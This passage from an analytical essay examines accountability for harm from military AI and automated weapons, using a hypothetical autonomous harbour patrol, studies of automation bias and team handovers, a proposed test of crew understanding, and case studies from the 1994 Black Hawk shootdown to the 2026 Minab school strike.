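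People do not always blame the human, however. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's argument. A general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but its pilot kills a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was a human in half of the stories and an autonomous system in the other half. Participants were quite willing to hold the system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. The software became a scapegoat, as Nissenbaum feared. The general was far from the scene, though, and people might be less willing to excuse a petty officer with a stop button in front of her.

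Observers seem to misjudge operators. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), Douer and Meyer had one participant work with an automated system while another watched. The operators tended to attribute bad results to the system, while the observers gave too little weight to how good the system was and how sensible it had been to rely on it. The members of an inquiry are all observers, so they should establish what the operator knew about the machine before they judge her for trusting it.

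Devitt describes operators who are good soldiers but whom an institution has "cooked" by putting them where they cannot decide well. They differ from "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to decide. On this account, people can be blamed only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to do so.

AI can take away that understanding without anyone noticing. In one of Devitt's examples, developers trained a model during the COVID-19 pandemic on scans of patients who were standing up or lying down. Those lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, so the model learned to predict illness from posture. A doctor who saw only the prediction could not have known this. If the boats' software has learned to recognise attack craft by the dark water in its training pictures, Vass cannot know it either, and Vass's presence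 at the console gives a false impression of control.

Devitt expects some operators in this position to become detached from their work and others to suffer moral injury. A detached operator needs a real decision to make, but an operator with moral injury may blame herself for a decision that was never really hers. Being legally cleared may do little to help her. She may need someone in authority to explain in detail who chose the ten seconds, who approved the tests and why she could not have known.

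Devitt proposes treating such harm as a workplace hazard, which an employer must assess in advance, like noise or toxic fumes. The chapter describes a method for doing this but reports no trial of it. The comparison is still a good one because it makes a named person answerable for the operators' condition. On the harbour patrol, that person could be Captain Holt, who would then have to certify both that the three boats can sail through a foggy night and that one petty officer can watch them all.

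## Teaching the chain and testing whether everyone understands it

A petty officer may be able to watch three boats easily and still be wrong about which three are hers. At any moment of a patrol, each participant should know who is currently accountable for the thing they depend on, which act would change that, and what to do if they aren't sure. The accountability record lists the first two, but nobody has time to read a table during a ten-second warning, so the people on the harbour patrol have to know the answers beforehand.

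| Participant | Must know at any moment | Act that would change it | If unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pryce, commander | Which operator has each boat | An operator accepts a boat | Ask each operator to name his or her boats, and use approval mode until the answers match |
| Lunn and Vass, operators | Whether a boat on offer has changed hands | The other operator accepts it | Keep watching the boat, and ask "Who has boat 4?" |
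| Doyle, planner | Whether his plan is the one in force | Another planner issues a replacement, or the patrol ends | Call Pryce before changing anything on the chart |
| Rask, software officer | Which version each boat runs, and who signed for it | A successor signs for the installed version | Hold the installation until a named person has signed |

The operators' rule is to assume that the boat is still theirs. If both assume this, two people watch one boat for a few seconds, which does little harm, whereas if neither does, nobody watches it. But the rule should cover only watching and stopping, because two operators both steering boat 4 could do as much damage as the stations that took the McCain's rudder from one another.

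### What forces teach now

Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016) offers guidance rather than official policy, based on what an American military training team observed among commanders and their staffs. It notes that commanders constantly talk about their "authorities", although American doctrine doesn't define the word. As senior commanders let lower levels approve more, more people need the same understanding of who may do what. The team therefore recommends building that understanding between levels of command and among partners, including civilian agencies and allies.

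Most of its methods are simple. Staffs draw up one table showing who can approve which action and another showing what each ally's national rules allow. A member of the operations centre, often a lawyer, keeps track of questions about the use of force. Commanders talk through typical scenarios with allies and ask what the allies can do, which the team found more useful than asking what they can't.

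Joint Staff J7 also explains which kinds of authority a commander can delegate. An American combatant commander, who runs operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, can delegate operational control of forces but not the full command authority that the law gives to that post. The paper is useful preparation for learning about accountability, but its subject is authority. A staff officer who had memorized both tables could say who may approve an attack ten minutes after a change of watch, but might not know who is accountable for it.

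Britain's material is closer to the subject. In 2024 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) held a competition for an AI ethics training tool, and a King's College London team led by David Whetham won the contract. The result, *UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*, is a set of online cards based on hundreds of interviews. The cards are arranged as a tree, with the ministry's principles in the trunk, ethical theory in the roots, practical questions in the leaves and case studies as the fruit. They are mainly for people who develop AI for the armed forces, many of whom have never studied ethics, so Lunn and Vass are not the intended readers. UK MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record that the ministry's advisers agreed nobody should treat the cards as a box-ticking exercise. The advisers also heard that an earlier set on military ethics exists in twelve languages, which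 is good evidence that people use such cards but doesn't show whether they learn from them.

One card, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, describes a system that recommends decisions to a commander and frees several staff officers for other work. In the worst case, a commander launches an urgent strike on the system's recommendation, but the data on civilian movements are wrong. Many civilians die, and the strike misses its objective. Readers have to decide whether the commander is accountable for approving the strike or the developers are accountable for the miscalculation.

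According to the card, they share accountability. Developers answer for the system's accuracy, the armed forces for training and guidelines, and commanders remain "ultimately accountable for their actions". This is correct but incomplete, and a trainee could take "ultimately" to mean that the commander answers for everything. Considering each act separately is more exact. The recommendation transferred no accountability. The approval made the commander accountable for the attack, and whoever accepted the system into service answers for accepting it with poor civilian data. The card also leaves out the official who gave the staff officers other work, even though one of them might have noticed the error.

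A trainer could turn this card into a drill by adding times and a change of command. The commander approves the strike at 14:00, and another commander relieves her at 14:06. At 14:10 a report arrives of families on the road, and the strike lands at 14:15. The first commander is accountable for approving the strike on the information she had, and the second is accountable for not suspending it after the report, if he could have done so in those five minutes. The published case includes neither times nor a change of command, so trainees never have to identify when accountability shifts.

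Another card, *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, comes closer to teaching a transfer of accountability. It borrows an analogy from Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, which compares an autonomous weapon to a dog whose owner answers for what it does. The reader agrees to look after a neighbour's dog and gets a note about its meals and favourite toy. If the dog bites the postman, the reader, who was in charge, is accountable, but so is the neighbour, who forgot to mention that the dog hates postmen. The example quickly shows why a handover needs a briefing. Trainees would learn more if they also had to say when they took charge, for instance when they agreed, when they picked up the lead, or when the neighbour drove away.

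National commitments mostly concern understanding the machine. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and can't do and to avoid relying on it too much. In Britain, JSP 936 requires people who work with AI to be suitably qualified and experienced. A petty officer could meet both standards and still think that an offer alone is enough to hand over a boat. Armed forces know how to teach handovers, because ships and flying schools have drilled the words for decades, but their teaching on AI and authorities makes little use of that experience.

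### What a hospital trial found about handovers

The closest large test of handover training took place in children's hospitals. Amy Starmer and colleagues published it in 2014 as *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. Junior doctors at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada learned to hand over each patient in a fixed order called I-PASS:

- illness severity
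- patient summary
- action list
- situation awareness and contingency plans, or what might go wrong and what to do then
- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points

The doctors also attended a two-hour workshop, spent an hour on role play and worked through a computer module. Senior doctors then watched them hand over real patients and gave feedback. Each hospital counted errors for six months, took six months to introduce the programme, and counted again for six months at the same time of year. The counts covered 10,740 admissions.

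| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from care that nobody could have prevented, per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable injuries by 30 per cent. Unpreventable injuries hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so something else may have contributed. Errors clearly fell at six of the nine hospitals, but the error rate rose slightly at two of the others. Errors in taking histories and examining patients dropped from 43 to none, a fall so complete that people may have changed how they recorded them. The nurses who collected the reports knew whether the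 programme had started, although the doctors who classified each incident did not.

Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* reports that harmful events fell by almost half in a later study that included adult patients and other kinds of hospitals. The hospital owns the copyright in I-PASS, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

Much of this should carry over to the midnight relief of a patrol commander. Like a doctor at the end of a shift, she has a few minutes to describe several cases, along with some faults that might become urgent. At two and a half minutes for each boat, the briefing would take a quarter of an hour. The method carries over less well to Lunn and Vass, who have only seconds. They can still have the receiver repeat the information and can still practise under observation, but Starmer and colleagues tested everything as one package,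 so nobody knows how much those two parts achieve alone. The trial also measured harm to patients but did not test whether the doctors knew who was accountable for each one.

### A little knowledge of AI

Lessons about the machine need some care, because people who know a little about AI may trust it more than people who know nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

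When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance that people would change their answer was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. The differences are modest, and there were probably few experts, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The study also compared people whose backgrounds already differed, rather than training them. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a one-day introduction to AI makes an operator safer.

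Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| Response to AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
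| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

The cadets were better at resisting bad advice but no better at accepting good advice. On the harbour patrol, an operator who distrusts a correct warning could let an attack craft reach the tanker, so training needs to cover both mistakes. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, whereas the public made almost no distinction. That suggests giving Lunn and Vass the test results for the boats' software before a general lecture on AI.

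Military training may not explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were all American, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later than the public. They also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, although the difference in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for this. Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, who include petty officers. Their experiment could not test whether people overlook a danger because the machine gives no warning, which is one of the mistakes a tired operator with three boats is most likely to make.

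### Teams with the same picture of the job

Psychologists call a team's common understanding of its work a shared mental model. In 2000, John Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of students fly simulated combat missions and compared how each student thought the parts of the job fitted together. Pairs who understood the job similarly cooperated better, and pairs that cooperated better did better on the missions.

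Team members can also have similar pictures that are wrong. In 2006, Bryan Edwards and colleagues studied 83 pairs who learned a difficult computer game over two weeks. Pairs with more similar pictures tended to have more accurate ones, but accuracy predicted their scores better than similarity did. In 2002, Michelle Marks and colleagues found that teams whose members learned something about one another's jobs developed more similar pictures of how to work together.

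The teams studied were small and worked in laboratories, and their pictures were of how to do a task. Accountability depends partly on a rule that somebody chose, such as which key press counts, and nobody can work that out from experience with the boats. So the research supports measuring whether a crew has the same correct picture, but it doesn't show how many accidents that would prevent. Learning one another's jobs is easy enough to try anyway. Doyle could spend an evening at the east console, and Lunn could sit beside Pryce during a change of command.

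### Stopping an exercise eight times

A navy can measure a crew's understanding by stopping an exercise without warning and asking everyone the same question. Researchers have long frozen flight simulators to test pilots' awareness of their surroundings. Applying the method to accountability is still a proposal and needs a trial with a real crew.

The six boats go out with unloaded guns, and a navy launch plays the trawler. An officer from outside the patrol stops the exercise eight times. At each stop the consoles go blank, nobody talks, and Pryce, Doyle, Rask, Lunn and Vass each have thirty seconds to write down the name of whoever they think is accountable at that point. The officer then compares the five answers with each other and with the accountability record.

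The question has to name a duty, as in "Who is accountable now for supervising boat 4?", so that it has only one right answer. "Who is accountable for boat 4?" has several, because Lunn is accountable for supervising it, Pryce for sending it out and Rask for its software version. The crew must also be able to answer "nobody". A few extra unscored stops at quiet moments keep the crew from guessing that every stop means something has just changed.

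The results below are invented.

| Moment | Accountable for what? | Record | Answers | Pairs that agree | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A technician loads the version Rask approved | Choosing the version | Rask | Rask 5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| 2. Lunn has offered boat 4, and Vass hasn't replied | Supervising boat 4 | Lunn | Lunn 3, Pryce 2 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| 3. Vass has accepted boat 4 | Supervising boat 4 | Vass | Vass 5 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
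| 4. A warning has cancelled Lunn's offer of boat 5 | Supervising boat 5 | Lunn | Lunn 3, Vass 2 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| 5. Pryce has let Lunn decide when to call a damaged boat home | The limits on his authority | Pryce | Pryce 3, Lunn 2 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| 6. Someone has connected the shore radar, and nobody has accepted accountability for its data | The quality of the data | Nobody | Pryce 2, Rask 2, nobody 1 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
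| 7. Sorley has heard Pryce's briefing but not relieved her | Whether the patrol continues | Pryce | Pryce 4, Sorley 1 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| 8. Sorley has relieved Pryce while boat 6 is out of contact in independent mode | The terms Pryce authorised for boat 6 | Pryce | Sorley 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

At the second moment, three people name Lunn, the operator, and two name Pryce, the commander. Five people make ten pairs. Three pairs agree on Lunn and one agrees on Pryce, so the score is 4 out of 10, the lowest possible when five people choose between two names. A single dissenter, as at the seventh moment, reduces the score from 10 to 6.

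The officer should then ask the two people who named Pryce why. They may have been thinking of the patrol as a whole, and if so they need practice in separating the two duties. Or they may believe that an offered boat reverts to the commander until somebody accepts it. That belief is dangerous, because if Lunn shared it, he would stop watching boat 4 as soon as he offered it.

### Agreement by chance, and agreement on the wrong name

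People who guess will sometimes agree. If all five had tossed a coin between Lunn and Pryce, half of the pairs would have agreed on average, so 4 of 10 is slightly worse than guessing. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa. The version for more than two people, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, is:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of pairs that agree, and C is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

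Over the eight moments, 50 of 80 pairs agree, so A is 0.625. To find C, imagine drawing two of the 40 answers at random, putting the first back before drawing the second. Pryce's name is on 11 of them, Lunn's on 8, Rask's and Vass's on 7 each and Sorley's on 6, and one answer is "nobody". The chance that both draws match is:

C = (11² + 8² + 7² + 7² + 6² + 1²) / 40² = 0.20

Kappa is therefore (0.625 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.53. For comparison, in the hospital trial the two doctors who classified each incident agreed 70 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.47.

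Kappa misleads if one name is nearly always right. Suppose the officer chose eight moments at which Pryce was accountable, and 39 of the 40 answers named her. Then 95 per cent of pairs would agree, yet kappa would be just below zero, because chance alone would produce about that much agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. So the test needs moments with different right answers. Eight moments are also too few for a precise score, and no research supports a particular pass mark.

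The eighth moment is the most worrying in the table because all five people agree on a wrong answer. They believe that a new commander takes over everything, including the terms Pryce signed for boat 6, and they probably learned this from the same briefing. Kappa doesn't show the mistake because it only measures whether the answers agree with each other. The last column compares the answers with the record, and only 24 of 40 match over the whole exercise.

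A shared mistake can last longer than a disagreement. If Lunn and Vass disagree about boat 4, one of them will probably object when the other does something unexpected. If everyone is wrong in the same way, as on the McCain's bridge, nobody has a reason to ask. When a whole crew contradicts the record, though, the officer should check the record first, because it may be out of date or name someone who had no authority over the decision.

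The officer can also ask each person to predict another's answer, which tests whether people know what the others know. At the second moment, Vass might correctly write "Lunn" but predict that Lunn will write "Vass". An officer who scored only the first question would count her answer as a success.

The navy should use the results for teaching and keep them out of personnel files. If giving a wrong name could keep Lunn from being promoted, he would have good reason to discuss his answers with Vass beforehand.

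### When to repeat the test

A good score applies only to the five people who earned it. If Vass is replaced, four of the ten pairs will include someone who has never taken the test. If Rask is replaced too, seven will. Sailors change posts often, so a crew that did well in March may be mostly different people by September. The people who work with a newcomer should retake the test with her, because her predecessor may have had habits that they took for rules.

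An operator from an allied country may not have the authority to accept every transfer. Joint Staff J7 notes that forces in a coalition under a lead nation normally stay under their own national command, while a NATO or United Nations mission usually puts them under a multinational commander. Suppose the west operator comes from a country that forbids its sailors to supervise a boat in independent mode, and she presses "accept" for boat 6. The other four believe she is now accountable for supervising it, but her own government may hold that she had no authority to accept it. Before the first patrol, the crew should go through the eight moments with her and write down which acts her national rules allow.

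Contractors are easy to leave out because they don't belong to the crew. If the builder's technician can restart a boat's software from his office, he needs a sixth answer sheet, and the number of pairs rises to fifteen. He should also name who is authorized to order him to restart a boat during a patrol. If he names his manager at the company, the navy has found a gap that the sailors' answers would not have revealed.

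An update can leave the whole crew wrong about a rule. If the old version let an operator accept a boat during a warning and the new one cancels the offer, all five people may still agree on the old rule. After each update, the crew needs to repeat only those of the eight moments that the new version affects. Rask can list these on each test report, and Pryce can keep the boats in harbour until the crew has gone through them again.

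## Establishing who was accountable after harm

A crew that answers every question correctly in harbour can still kill a fisherman on patrol. An investigator then has to work out who was accountable for what when the gun fired before asking whether anyone was at fault. Investigators who start with fault tend to stop once they have blamed the last person to touch the machine, the one in the moral crumple zone.

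### The order of work

Nobody should restart boat 4 until a technician from outside the patrol has copied its memory, because a restart may overwrite the last few minutes. The investigator can then fix the time of each act. This takes more than reading the logs, since every device has its own clock. Suppose Lunn has offered boat 4 to Vass, the boat fires around the time she accepts it, and the logs give these times:

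| Event | Boat's clock | Console's clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The boat sends a warning, and the console receives it | 02:10:02 | 02:10:09 |
| The gun fires | 02:10:12 | Not recorded |
| Vass accepts boat 4 | Not recorded | 02:10:14 |

The gun fired at 02:10:19, five seconds after Vass accepted. The recorded times put the shot two seconds before Vass accepted, when Lunn was still accountable for supervising the boat, but they need correcting. The two devices recorded the warning seven seconds apart, and a radio signal crosses a harbour in far less than a second, so the boat's clock was seven seconds slow.

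Next, the investigator collects the orders, the plan, the test reports and the accountability record, including its closed entries. Each must be the version in force at ten past two. If Doyle corrected the chart at three o'clock, the corrected chart is evidence of what he learned, but the boats were using the old one.

The investigator can now compare the recorded chain with what each participant believed. Before anyone shows Lunn, Vass and Pryce the logs, the investigator should ask each of them separately who was supervising boat 4 at 02:10:05, 02:10:12 and 02:10:19. If Lunn names Vass all three times, he thought his offer was enough. His mistake doesn't change who was accountable, but the reason for it matters. He may have ignored his training, or an instructor may have taught him the wrong rule.

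People speak more freely if they know how the navy will use their answers. Many armed forces run a safety inquiry separately from any inquiry into misconduct, and usually keep witness statements from the safety inquiry out of disciplinary proceedings. The two inquiries can reach different results from the same facts. After an Iranian drone killed six soldiers in Kuwait, a US official said that the Army's inquiry looked for facts and circumstances, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach (*Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, Associated Press, published by WSOC-TV, December 2026). The inquiry recommended no discipline, but that is weak evidence that nobody was at fault, because the investigators had not set out to find fault. One wounded officer complained to Congress and asked for an investigation from outside the Army.

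Only at the end does the investigator separate individual fault, command failure and system failure.

| Finding | What the investigator must establish | Example from the harbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual fault | A person had a duty, had the means and knowledge to carry it out, and didn't | Vass saw fishing nets on the screen, had time to press stop, and ignored them |
| Command failure | Someone in charge set up or supervised the operation badly | Pryce knew that operators need eight seconds to judge a warning, but allowed handovers during one |
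| System failure | Trained people acting reasonably would probably have caused the same harm | The console hid a new warning behind the message offering a boat |

One death can involve all three. Command failure is broader than command responsibility, which requires that a subordinate committed a crime. Investigators who find a system failure should also name who approved the console and who has the authority to change it. The person who approved it may have acted reasonably at the time, but will not have that excuse if the same screen hides a second warning a year later.

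### What a log must contain

An investigator can do this work only if the navy decided before the patrol what its machines would record.

| Entry | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| The time, with a regular check of each device against one shared clock | Which act came first |
| Every offer, acceptance, refusal and override, including failed attempts | Who had control, and who tried to take it |
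| The mode and settings, and who changed them | Whether the boat could fire without approval |
| The software version | Whose tests and signature covered it |
| The sensor data and the label the software produced | Whether the software misread a clear picture or had only a poor one |
| What appeared on each screen, and which alarms sounded | What the operator could have known |
| Each command, with the times of sending and arrival | Whether an order to stop came too late |
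| The source and age of the intelligence behind each target, and who last checked it | Whether people relied on old information |
| Faults, lost links and gaps in the recording | What nobody ashore could have seen or stopped |

The entry for what was visible on screen is easy to leave out because engineers usually record what a machine sends. A warning that reached the console may have been hidden behind another window. The entry for intelligence is also easy to leave out because the information may have come from another organisation years earlier.

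The boats should send copies of their logs ashore whenever they have a link, and someone whose actions do not appear in the logs should keep those copies. The contract must require the builder to supply the data in a form others can read. The logs will still show only what people did at a machine. If Pryce considers switching to approval mode at two o'clock and decides against it, no console will record that decision, so her orders should require her to write it down.

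### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Fifteen were American, and the others were British, French, Turkish and Kurdish. The helicopters were taking part in an international operation to protect the Kurds, and the fighters were there to keep Iraqi aircraft out of the area. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of 19, was supposed to keep track of everyone.

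The Air Force's investigation board found that the fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters, that the AWACS crew failed to intervene, and that commanders never properly included the Army's helicopters in the air operation. Electronic identification also failed. The helicopters were transmitting a code for flights outside the zone because their crews did not know that a different one applied inside it.

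In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer, used the official evidence to investigate why so many trained people had done nothing to stop the attack. He found that several of them had reason to think someone else was dealing with it.

Aboard the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and another handled aircraft inside it. The Black Hawks had entered the zone but were still on the first controller's radio frequency, as had become usual for helicopters. Each controller could consider them the other's responsibility, the first because they were inside the zone and the second because they were still talking to the first. More senior officers on board left the matter to the controllers.

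The fighter pilots expected the AWACS crew to tell them about friendly aircraft, while the crew expected the pilots to identify the aircraft they could see. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, called out two Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation that they were Hinds.

Snook calls this process practical drift. Each group gradually departs from written procedures in ways that make its own work easier, while assuming that the other groups still follow them. Leaving the helicopters on their old frequency did no harm on most days, but it became dangerous when the fighter pilots depended on the AWACS crew having followed the written procedure.

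This explains the silence convincingly, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. However far the AWACS crew had drifted from the rules, the wingman could still have answered that he couldn't tell what type the aircraft were. The officers who ran the operation are also accountable, because they had the authority to check whether crews still followed the rules and did not check.

The consequences for individuals were limited. In 1995, a court martial acquitted Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the AWACS controllers, of dereliction of duty. The Air Force dropped negligent homicide charges against the wingman, and the lead pilot testified under immunity. After public criticism, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, added critical letters to several officers' files and barred both pilots and three of the AWACS officers from flying duties for at least three years.

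The harbour navy would repeat the controllers' mistake if one order assigned boats to supervisors by side of the harbour and another assigned them by the console that steers them. A boat that crossed from east to west would then have two assigned supervisors, and each could reasonably leave its supervision to the other.

### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system mislabelled friendly aircraft, whereas no software had chosen the helicopters in 1994. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. Between the two shootings, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar after his instruments warned that it was locking on to him,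 but nobody was hurt.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found faults in the Patriot system's software, its crew's preparation and the commanders' decisions. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that label were very broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and within their rules, but their training had focused much more on recognising threats than false alarms. Commanders had deployed the battery before all its communications equipment arrived, which left the crew without a good link to the headquarters that might have corrected the label.

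Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a different sequence leading to White's death. After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that they wouldn't fire automatically. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not mean this as an order to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, the system fired as soon as they were ready.

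That order removed the last obstacle to an attack because the machine was in automatic mode; in manual mode, it would have committed nobody to one. Whoever gives such an order is accountable for its effect in the machine's actual mode, unless nobody told them the mode and they had no reason to ask. The officers who combined a standby rule with automatic firing are accountable for a safeguard that one ordinary order could undo.

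The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust it, and it recommended more human oversight. It also compared the number of coalition flights, about 41,000, with the number of enemy ballistic missiles, which was nine. Even a very good classifier is dangerous when friendly flights outnumber missiles by that much. If it caught every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for one, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who knew that proportion would have good reason to hesitate, but operators can't work it out from a console.

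No soldier is publicly known to have faced a court martial over any of the three deaths. Based on the British findings, that seems fair to the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they did what their superiors had taught them. The people who wrote the classification criteria and sent the battery out without its full communications had more time to decide, but public accounts include far less about them.

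### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul. They were Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces had intelligence that another attack was coming in a white Toyota Corolla. They followed Ahmadi's Corolla for about eight hours and mistook his errands for preparations for an attack. People operated the drone remotely throughout and decided to fire.

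The military first defended the strike. After journalists traced Ahmadi's movements, General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, admitted the mistake on 17 September and said he was fully responsible for it. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had played no part in the operation, then reviewed the strike.

Said found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to confirmation bias (the tendency to fit new information to an existing belief), errors in carrying out the strike, and poor communication. The team had followed the wrong Corolla, though the intelligence about a Corolla was not itself the problem. The video showed a child about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended that strike teams share information better, check more carefully for civilians, and include people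 whose job is to challenge the team's assumptions.

He left discipline to the commanders. McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, recommended no punishment, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation in December. The Pentagon's spokesman said that procedures had broken down and that the deaths had not resulted from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

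Nobody was disciplined because the Pentagon treated the deaths as a system failure. That reasoning is defensible for an analyst who misread one image under the threat of another bombing. It is less persuasive when applied to everyone involved, because confirmation bias is a well-known danger and commanders could have appointed someone before August 2021 to argue the other side. McKenzie, who had publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, helped decide that nobody would be punished. He faced no formal consequence himself, so his accountability was incomplete. Much of Said's review remained classified, so Ahmadi's relatives could not judge whether the Pentagon was right to call the deaths a system failure.

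### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media have reported 168, and Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that nobody has produced a final count.

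The American investigation remains unpublished. Within a week of the strike, military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. A preliminary finding in March was that Central Command had made a targeting mistake by using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, which summarises reports from several news organisations. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. By July, the investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The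 Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN.

In September, officials involved in the investigation told reporters that it had been nearly complete for months. In The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, unnamed sources describe a plan to withhold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. In October, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would compel the report's release. As of early December, the report does not appear to have been made public.

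Most of what is known about the findings therefore comes from anonymous officials, who described an accumulation of small decisions to the Los Angeles Times. Builders had separated the school from the compound by 2017. An American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so staff had little time to check each one.

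Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon had strengthened such teams after the Kabul strike, but Hegseth had since dismantled most of them. No one from these teams reviewed the school site. The rules did not require a review, although reviews had become routine. Nobody knows whether one would have caught the error.

The officials also blamed excessive reliance on AI in Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff prepare targets. Some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since added a function that looks for such inconsistencies,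 according to a person familiar with the matter.

People reportedly trusted the software to make a check that, according to Palantir, was not part of its function. None of this shows that AI chose the school or launched the missiles. An investigator should ask who was supposed to tell Central Command's staff what Maven did not check. NDTV reported that the revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April after the strike, warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

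A United Nations fact-finding mission went further than the unnamed officials and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the United States acted on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, did not adequately verify it, and was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. That is recklessness, which may not be enough for every war crimes court. Gulf News reports that the White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and that the State Department rejected the findings as not credible.

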